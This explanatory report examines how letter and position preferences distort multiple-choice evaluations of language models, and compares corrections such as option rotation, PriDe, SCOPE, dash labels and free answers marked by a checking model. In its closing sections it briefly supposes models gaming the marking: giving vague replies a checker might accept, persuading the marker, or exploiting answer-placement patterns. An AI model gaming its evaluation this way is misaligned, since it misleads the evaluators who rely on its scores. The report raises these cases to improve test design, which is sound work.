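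The extraction model can err in the other direction by answering the question itself. Molfese and colleagues wrote replies that did not settle on any option. In one version of this test, the larger of their two extraction models assigned a letter to 59% of the replies, and 68% of those letters were correct. The model being tested could therefore get credit for what the extraction model knows. They designed these replies to provoke the error, so it is probably much rarer in ordinary tests.

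Unreadable replies are still a problem with recent models. In Satla and Nagaraj's main collection, GPT-5.2 gave 2,246 usable replies to 2,250 requests, while GPT-5 gave 11. They say low counts of usable replies may be due to unsupported settings, missing replies or invalid formats. If an evaluator marked every missing answer as wrong, GPT-5 would appear almost unable to do the tasks.

### Surveys without a correct answer

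Researchers also give models questionnaires about opinions and values. These have no answer key, so a model's preference for a particular letter shows up as an opinion rather than a loss of accuracy.

Suppose a survey asks how much a city should spend on buses, and the options are "much more", "a little more", "the same" and "less". The model from the earlier example has no view and picks A 55% of the time and each other letter 15%, so 70% of its answers seem to favour higher spending. If the researcher reverses the list, that figure falls to 30%. Averaging the two orders gives 35% for each extreme and 15% for each middle option, which makes a model with no opinion look polarized. All four options get 25% only when each has appeared at every letter equally often.

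Letter and position preferences can be extreme when nothing else guides the choice. Satla and Nagaraj told models to choose among four meaningless labels, ZK, MP, RV and QT, and varied their order. Grok 3 chose the first option in all 50 trials. A Cohere Command model chose RV in 47 of 48 usable replies, wherever it appeared. Across all models and sets of labels, the first option's share of choices differed significantly from a quarter in 477 of 711 tests, falling above it in 266 and below it in 211. If a survey always listed the same answer first, Grok 3's preference for the first option could therefore look like a unanimous opinion.

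Questions with real content can give a much smaller effect. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) randomizes the order of the answer options in its questions about international crises. Claude chose position A in 22.1% of its 29,580 answers about escalation, and each of the other four positions in 18.8% to 20.0%. With this many answers, chance is very unlikely to produce the excess at A, but the excess is only 2 percentage points over an even split. In a survey with a fixed order, an effect of this size would matter only if two answers were almost equally popular.

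A model's preference among meaningless labels also does little to predict how it behaves on an exam. Across 17 models, Satla and Nagaraj found a correlation of 0.04 (95% interval −0.26 to 0.33) between the strength of this preference and the number of extra answers that changed on the reasoning questions after relabelling. An opinion survey probably lies between the two tasks, because its options mean something but the model may have little reason to prefer one. Researchers therefore have to measure the position effect on the survey itself.

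### Unstable scores, wrong rankings and invalid tests

Critics may cite a model's preference for certain answer letters to argue that its score is unstable, that a ranking is wrong, or that a test does not measure the ability it is named after. Each of these claims needs different evidence.

There is strong evidence that scores are unstable for small models and for open models from 2023 and 2024. For recent models, the evidence varies with the model and the set-up. In Satla and Nagaraj's tests, GPT-5.1 to 5.4 changed many individual answers but kept similar total scores, while GPT-5.5 and 5.6 changed almost no answers. Even when the total stays the same, changed answers matter to someone who needs a particular answer to be right.

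The results support only the claim that the order of models with similar scores is uncertain. Proving that a ranking is wrong is harder, because it requires a more accurate ranking to compare with, and one shuffled version of a test is no more correct than the original. The results also do not show that letter preferences reverse large gaps on ordinary tests, except perhaps for weak models with extreme preferences, or that they have determined which frontier model ranks first.

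A separate question is whether a test measures the ability it is named for. Romanou and colleagues split the variation in a model's right and wrong answers into differences between questions and differences between versions of the same question. Differences between versions made up about half of the variation for most of the open models and more than a quarter for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. On MMLU and GPQA, they made up more than half. Some of this is randomness, since each version ran only once. The researchers suggest that many models now have similar knowledge of the subjects in these two benchmarks, so sensitivity to the prompt accounts for more of the remaining differences. On GPQA, guessing is another possible explanation, because guesses change easily between versions.

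An evaluator could remove most of this instability by averaging results over many option orders and wordings, so the instability doesn't show that MMLU fails to measure knowledge. Averaging would not help if the test rewarded something other than the ability it is meant to measure. For example, a model that rules out implausible options can do so in any order, so its average score would still overstate its ability to answer without seeing the options.

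The best evidence that tests measure the wrong thing therefore comes from changing the task. The copying that Nowak and colleagues found on meaningless questions is an extreme case, because every example had the same correct letter. A more realistic change is to remove the options and have models write their own answers. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3 32B dropped considerably in the MMLU-Pro ranking after this change. The multiple-choice ranking had placed those two too high for someone who wants to know which model answers questions best without options.

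## Which corrections work, and what do they cost?

An evaluator can correct for letter and position preferences by changing how a model takes the test, adjusting its answers afterwards, or removing the options. Asking the model to be fair is easy but doesn't work. When Zheng and colleagues told GPT-3.5 Turbo that the options were in random order and that it should consider them without bias, the standard deviation of its recall across option letters rose slightly, from 5.5 to 6.1 points on MMLU and from 3.3 to 3.9 on ARC.

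The more serious corrections differ widely in cost. These are the numbers of model calls for a test of 1,000 four-option questions:

| Correction | Calls to the tested model | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Rotating every question | 4,000 | None |
| Dividing out the letter prior (PriDe) | 1,150 | The probabilities of the letters |
| Placing answers by measured preference (SCOPE) | 1,000, plus thousands of short prompts | A separate version of the test for each model |
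| Dashes instead of letters | 1,000 | A small model that compares texts |
| Free answers | 1,000 | 1,000 calls to a checking model, and questions that make sense without options |

Pruning a model's final matrix, as Choi and colleagues did, adds no calls per question, but it changes the model being evaluated.

### Averaging over rotations

After four rotations, counting the original order, each option has appeared once at each letter. If a model guesses A, B, C and D with probabilities p_A, p_B, p_C and p_D, its average chance of hitting the correct answer is

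(p_A + p_B + p_C + p_D) / 4 = 1/4

Whichever letters a model prefers, averaging the four scores removes the advantage it gets when correct answers happen to fall on those letters. Averaging does not restore the points the model loses when its preference overrides its partial knowledge of the answer.

Averaging the options' probabilities can restore some of those points. In the earlier barometer example, the model favours "pressure" over "temperature" but is biased towards D. It is wrong in the one rotation that puts "temperature" at D and right in the other three, so its average score is 0.75. If the evaluator instead averages each option's probability over the four rotations, "pressure" gets 39% and "temperature" 30%, and the combined answer is correct.

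Zheng and colleagues used this second method. On ARC, it raised the accuracy of their 20 models by an average of 5.7 points and lowered the standard deviation of recalls by 8.6 points. Llama 2 7B's accuracy rose from 36.0% to 55.8%. These scores measure the model combined with the averaging procedure, so someone who asks the model a question once will not get that accuracy.

Four rotations do not cover every order, and most options keep the same neighbours throughout. Using all 24 orders would fix this but take six times as many model runs, and a five-option question has 120 orders. Neighbours probably matter little, because Zheng and colleagues got similar results with other sets of four orders in which each option appeared under each letter once. But rotation can't remove a preference for long or confident wording, because the wording moves with the option.

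### Counting only questions that are right every time

A stricter rule gives credit for a question only if the model answers it correctly in all four rotations. Ali took this rule from MMBench, a test for models that accept images. It makes lucky guesses very rare. If each guess is a fresh draw from the same letter preference, then

P(right in all four) = p_A × p_B × p_C × p_D ≤ (1/4)⁴ = 1/256

The limit is 1/256 because the product of four numbers that add up to 1 is largest when they are equal. The example model that guesses A 55% of the time and each other letter 15% has a chance of 0.55 × 0.15³, or about 1 in 540. A model that always guesses A has no chance. A model that knows nothing about 500 questions should get at most about two right by luck, compared with 125 from random guessing in a single run.

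The limit applies only to guesses based on an option's letter. A model that always picks the longest option picks the same text in every rotation and gets full credit whenever that text is correct. Partial knowledge also raises the odds of getting full credit by guessing. A model that can rule out two options and guesses evenly between the other two has a 1 in 16 chance of being right in all four rotations.

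The rule also fails to correct for letter preferences that sway a model when it partly knows the answer. The model in the barometer example prefers "pressure" based on content, but it gets no credit because its letter preference overrides that choice in one of the four rotations. An unbiased model with the same belief would get full credit. The stricter rule therefore removes points that a model gains by luck from its letter preference, but it can increase the points that the model loses because of it.

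Ali raises this possibility for Llama-3.2-1B, which answered A to most questions. After Ali applied the rule to all 24 models, their answers still showed a faint pattern that overall ability did not explain. The pattern was no longer significant when Llama-3.2-1B was removed, but it also disappeared when one model from each of two near-identical pairs was removed, so a remaining letter preference is only one possible cause.

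Requiring four right answers also magnifies the effect of other errors. Only 1.3% of the 48,000 replies in Ali's experiment were unreadable, yet 217 of the 500 questions had at least one such reply from some model in some rotation. A model that randomly gets 5% of the answers it knows wrong would get credit for 81% of them under the rule with four options and 60% with ten. Reordering the options also changes the meaning of some questions. In Ali's sample, 23 questions had options that referred to other options, such as "both A and B".

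### Dividing out the letter preference

Rotating every question is wasteful if a model has roughly the same preference throughout a test. PriDe, which Zheng and colleagues proposed in 2023, estimates the preference from a few questions and corrects the rest by calculation:

1. The evaluator rotates a small share of the questions, such as 5%, and records the probability of each letter every time.
2. For each question, the evaluator averages the logarithm of each letter's probability over the rotations. Every option has stood behind every letter once, so the content contributes equally to all the averages, and the differences between them come from the letters.
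3. Converting these averages back into probabilities gives a prior for each question, and the mean over the questions is the model's general prior.
4. On the remaining questions, the evaluator divides each letter's probability by its prior and rescales the results to add up to 1.

Suppose a model slightly prefers A to B on one question, but its prior for A is twice as high as for any other letter:

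| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed probability | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Prior | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Observed ÷ prior | 1.125 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Corrected probability | 0.29 | 0.52 | 0.13 | 0.06 |

The answer changes from A to B. None of this requires the answer key, so the method can't favour correct answers by design.

These are the average changes for the 20 models on ARC, in percentage points:

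| Correction | Calls per question | Standard deviation of recalls | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing the letters | 1 | −5.1 | −2.9 |
| PriDe, 5% of questions rotated | 1.15 | −5.6 | +1.3 |
| PriDe, 40% rotated | 2.2 | −7.3 | +2.9 |
| PriDe, 80% rotated | 3.4 | −8.5 | +4.9 |
| All questions rotated | 4 | −8.6 | +5.7 |

With 5% of the questions rotated, PriDe achieves about two thirds of the reduction in bias using little more than a quarter of the calls, but it improves accuracy much less. Most of the gain in the lower rows comes from the questions the evaluator rotated anyway, and the division adds only about one point.

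PriDe can also make a small bias larger. Llama 2 70B had a standard deviation of 2.3 points on ARC, and PriDe raised it to 5.2. One likely reason is that PriDe subtracts the same preference for every question, while the model's actual preference may vary. A prior estimated on one subject worked reasonably well on others, but accuracy dropped slightly when the subjects were very different.

PriDe also needs probabilities, which is a bigger obstacle today. They weren't available for GPT-3.5 Turbo, so Zheng and colleagues estimated them by drawing 100 answers for each prompt, which cancels the saving. PriDe also has little effect when a model reasons before answering, because the letter it chooses then often has a probability close to 100% and remains the most likely after the division.

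### Putting answers in unpopular positions

*SCOPE* (Jeong, Kim and Whangbo, 2025) measures a model's position preference without any test questions. It sends the model thousands of prompts that tell it to choose one of several options made of random letters, and counts how often the model picks each position. If the model picks position i with probability p_i, *SCOPE* places the correct answer to each real question there with a probability proportional to 1/p_i, so the positions the model prefers hold the correct answer less often. It also gives every option the same label.

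A model that guesses by position alone is then right with probability

n / Σ(1/p_i) ≤ 1/n

where n is the number of options. Jeong and colleagues describe this as equalizing the chance of a lucky guess, but the two sides are equal only for a model with no position preference. The example model that picks A 55% of the time would guess correctly 18% of the time instead of 25%. If it knows 60% of the answers, it scores 67%, while an unbiased model with the same knowledge scores 70%. Placing the correct answer at each position equally often gives both models 70% and requires no measurement of their preferences.

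The method also assumes that a model guesses on exam questions as it does on meaningless ones. Satla and Nagaraj found a near-zero correlation between the two kinds of behaviour, which makes this assumption doubtful. The formula fails if a model never picks one of the positions, because it then divides by zero. This happened with Grok 3 when it chose among four meaningless labels.

A second step separates the correct answer from the distractor most similar to it. When the correct answer is at A, that distractor is placed at B 9% of the time, at C 24% and at D 67%. In a preliminary test, this lowered the rate at which Claude 3 Haiku chose the similar distractor from 42.2% to 33.4% and barely changed its accuracy. But a model could learn to exploit the new pattern, since the correct answer and the similar distractor now tend to be at opposite ends of the list.

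The results support a narrower conclusion than Jeong and colleagues draw. They asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet 500 CommonsenseQA questions five times each. With SCOPE, the number it got right all five times rose from 337 to 398, and the number it got wrong all five times rose from 34 to 59. It was right at least three times out of five on 419 questions without SCOPE and 417 with it. SCOPE made the answers steadier without making more of them correct. The options stayed in the same order for all five runs, so the steadier answers do not show that the model became less sensitive to order.

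### Dashes instead of letters

Nowak and colleagues replace the option letters with dashes. The model reasons and then repeats the full text of its chosen option. A small embedding model, which gives similar texts similar lists of numbers, then selects the option closest to this reply, so slightly reworded answers still count. The method needs one call per question and no access to probabilities. On CommonsenseQA, it took Gemma-3-12B about 3% more time than the usual format.

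The researchers compared the two formats on 13 models and five sets of questions. For each model, they measured how much its accuracy varied between the original order and the runs of the answer-moving test. These are the average ratios of the variance with dashes to the variance with letters:

| Questions | Variance ratio |
|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 0.11 |
| INCLUDE, in four European languages | 0.23 |
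| ARC | 0.33 |
| GPQA | 0.49 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.99 |
| All five | 0.33 |

Cutting the variance to a third reduces the standard deviation, its square root, by a little over 40%. The set-up encouraged copying letters from the few-shot examples on every benchmark except GPQA, and some of the improvement comes from reducing that copying. The drop in standard deviation on GPQA, about 30%, is therefore the fairest guide to ordinary use.

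The averages also give great weight to models that hardly varied to begin with. Qwen3-14B's variance on ARC nearly tripled, but only from 0.03 to 0.10, which makes no practical difference.

On MMLU-Pro, the dashes did not reduce the variation on average. With letters, Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 58.5% in the original order but averaged 43.2% over all the orders. With dashes, the corresponding scores were 52.8% and 39.6%. Nowak and colleagues attribute such drops to position bias, which their method does not try to correct. But if the correct answers are spread fairly evenly across positions, a fixed position preference should leave this average close to the original score. Something else probably contributes, either about the original order, such as memorized questions, or about the altered examples.

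Accuracy also fell when dashes replaced letters. In the original order, the 13 models' average on MMLU-Pro fell from 55.4% to 52.9%, and GPT-OSS-20B's score on GPQA fell from 46.7% to 36.4%. The models may have lost an unfair advantage or found the format harder, or the program may have matched their answers badly. Dashes also do not stop all copying from the examples. Nemotron-Cascade-8B, like GPT-OSS-20B, still scored far above chance on the random-word questions, with 49%.

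### Free answers and a second model

Dropping the options completely removes letter and position preferences, and stops models from eliminating options or working backward from them, but the answers are harder to mark. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* gives the question, the free answer and the reference answer to a second model, which checks only whether the two answers mean the same thing, so it doesn't need to be able to answer the question itself. If the reference is "pressure", a reply of "the pressure of the atmosphere" should match.

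To test the checkers, the researchers first used difficult mathematics problems, on which a program can mark free answers reliably. They compared several ways of scoring Qwen2.5-7B with that program's verdicts. Scott's π measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 for perfect agreement:

| Scoring method | Scott's π |
|---|---|
| Free answer, DeepSeek-V3 compares it with the reference | 0.98 |
| Free answer, Qwen3-1.7B compares it with the reference | 0.97 |
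| Free answer, DeepSeek-V3 judges it without a reference | 0.72 |
| Model judges each option true or false separately | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Cloze scoring | 0.07 |

A very small checker with the reference answer did better than a very large one without it. The true-or-false method estimated Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy at about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching, but the two methods often differed on which questions the model had got right. A plausible total therefore does not show that a scoring method works. The low figure for multiple choice does not show that the multiple-choice marks were wrong, because the comparison takes free answers as the standard.

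Two of the researchers marked about 800 answers by hand on each of two tests, MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond. Recent large models used as checkers agreed with a person about as well as the two people agreed with each other, and small Qwen3 models came close. Rankings stayed almost the same with three different checkers, none of which noticeably favoured its own answers.

Across 17 tested models, free answers checked by DeepSeek-V3 cost no more than multiple choice, including the cost of the checker. With the smaller Llama 4 Scout as the checker, they could cost less. The tested models wrote longer replies when given options, often because their first result was not in the list and they started again or checked each option.

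Many questions don't work without their answer options, though. "Which of the following is correct?" can't be answered without the list, and other questions have several good answers, only one of which the test makers listed. An automatic filter reduced MMLU-Pro from about 12,000 questions to 5,500. The researchers then examined 800 of these and kept 493. They kept 126 of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond. The losses were heaviest in subjects such as law, psychology and history, so science and mathematics make up a larger share of the converted test. A model that is strong in law could rank lower just because fewer law questions remain.

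Comparing answers with a reference also doesn't suit translations, summaries, proofs or programs, which can be right in many ways. The researchers did not test whether the checker would wrongly accept a vague reply or one that names several answers. Developers who train models to do well on such a test would have a reason to try such replies.

### Better questions and different marking

Balepur and colleagues argue that many of the problems start with the questions themselves, which the corrections so far leave unchanged, and that people who build tests for language models ignore methods educators have used for decades. They recommend checking every question against written rules before use. Distractors should be definitely wrong, hard to rule out without knowledge, and free of clues in their wording. A language model can do part of the checking. OpenAI's o1, for example, used such a list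 of rules to flag faults in an unanswerable MMLU question. But these judgements are not always reliable, so the researchers favour having people and models check questions together.

*BenchMarker* (2026) tested ten models from four developers on questions with and without flaws. The models did worse on questions that broke at least two writing rules and better on questions that had probably leaked into training data. Questions that models could answer from the options alone showed no consistent difference after a correction for how the models answered them that way. *BenchMarker* concludes that writing errors are the most urgent to fix. However, the flawed and unflawed questions were different questions, so the badly written ones may also have covered harder material. Rewriting the flawed questions and retesting the models would settle this.

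Other repairs change the marking. With negative marking, a model loses points for a wrong answer and may decline to answer. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one costs c points, answering is worthwhile only when

P(correct) > c / (1 + c)

With a penalty of c = 1/3 point per wrong answer, as in the formula scoring used in schools, the confidence threshold for answering is 25%, so a blind guess on a four-option question breaks even. With c = 1, the threshold is 50%. The penalty therefore discourages letter guessing only if the model's confidence is low when it guesses. An overconfident model will keep answering and lose points, so its score reflects calibration as well as knowledge. That may be desirable, but it makes the score harder to compare with an ordinary one.

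Balepur and colleagues also describe elimination scoring, in which a test taker crosses out options until unsure. If, on a four-option question, each distractor crossed out earns 1 point and crossing out the correct answer loses 3, someone who removes two distractors and stops gets 2 points out of 3 for partial knowledge, while crossing out one option at random earns 0.75 − 0.75 = 0 on average. Another method has the test taker give a probability for every option. Schools rarely use such methods, partly because they make pupils anxious, but that concern doesn't apply to language models. These methods work with one call per question, but they don't remove a letter preference, since a model that favours A may also cross it out less often.

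Item analysis uses models' answers to find bad questions. If strong models miss a question more often than weak ones do, the answer key may be wrong or the wording misleading. Item response theory makes this comparison systematic, and the nominal response model extends it to individual distractors. The analysis needs no new model calls if answers from many models are already available. But an expert still has to read each flagged question, because strong models can also share a real misconception. Deleting flagged questions automatically would remove some of the most informative ones.

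### Repair the format or leave it?

The best argument for abandoning multiple choice is that no arrangement of the options requires a model to come up with an answer on its own. Attempts to remove clues from the options have also had mixed success. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* reports that Qwen3-4B, trained to pick correct answers from the options alone, scored 87% on held-out questions from HellaSwag and 93% on those from GoldenSwag, a subset of HellaSwag that other researchers had selected to reduce such problems.

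Adding distractors did not help either. From the options alone, the trained program scored 39% on MMLU, where chance is 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, where chance is about 11%. GPT-4 Turbo had written many of the extra distractors in MMLU-Pro. These results show that the options contain usable clues, but not that an ordinary model uses them. Without this training, Qwen3-4B scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro when tested the same way.

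Balepur and colleagues agree with much of this. They recommend free-form answers for many purposes, as well as a format in which the model chooses an option and explains why. But they also argue for repairing multiple choice, because choosing is sometimes the ability being tested. A model that judges other models' answers has to compare given texts, and multiple choice also suits tests of reading comprehension. For such uses, a test without options would measure the wrong thing, so writing better distractors and rotating the options are worth the effort.

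Even evaluators interested in free answers have reasons to keep some multiple-choice questions. Most of MMLU-Pro's questions can't be used as free-answer questions without rewriting, which takes expert work. Multiple-choice marking also leaves less room for a model to gain a point by persuading the marker. The answer-matching paper suggests reporting both scores for now, because a model that does well only when another model marks its answers may have learned to exploit the marking model.
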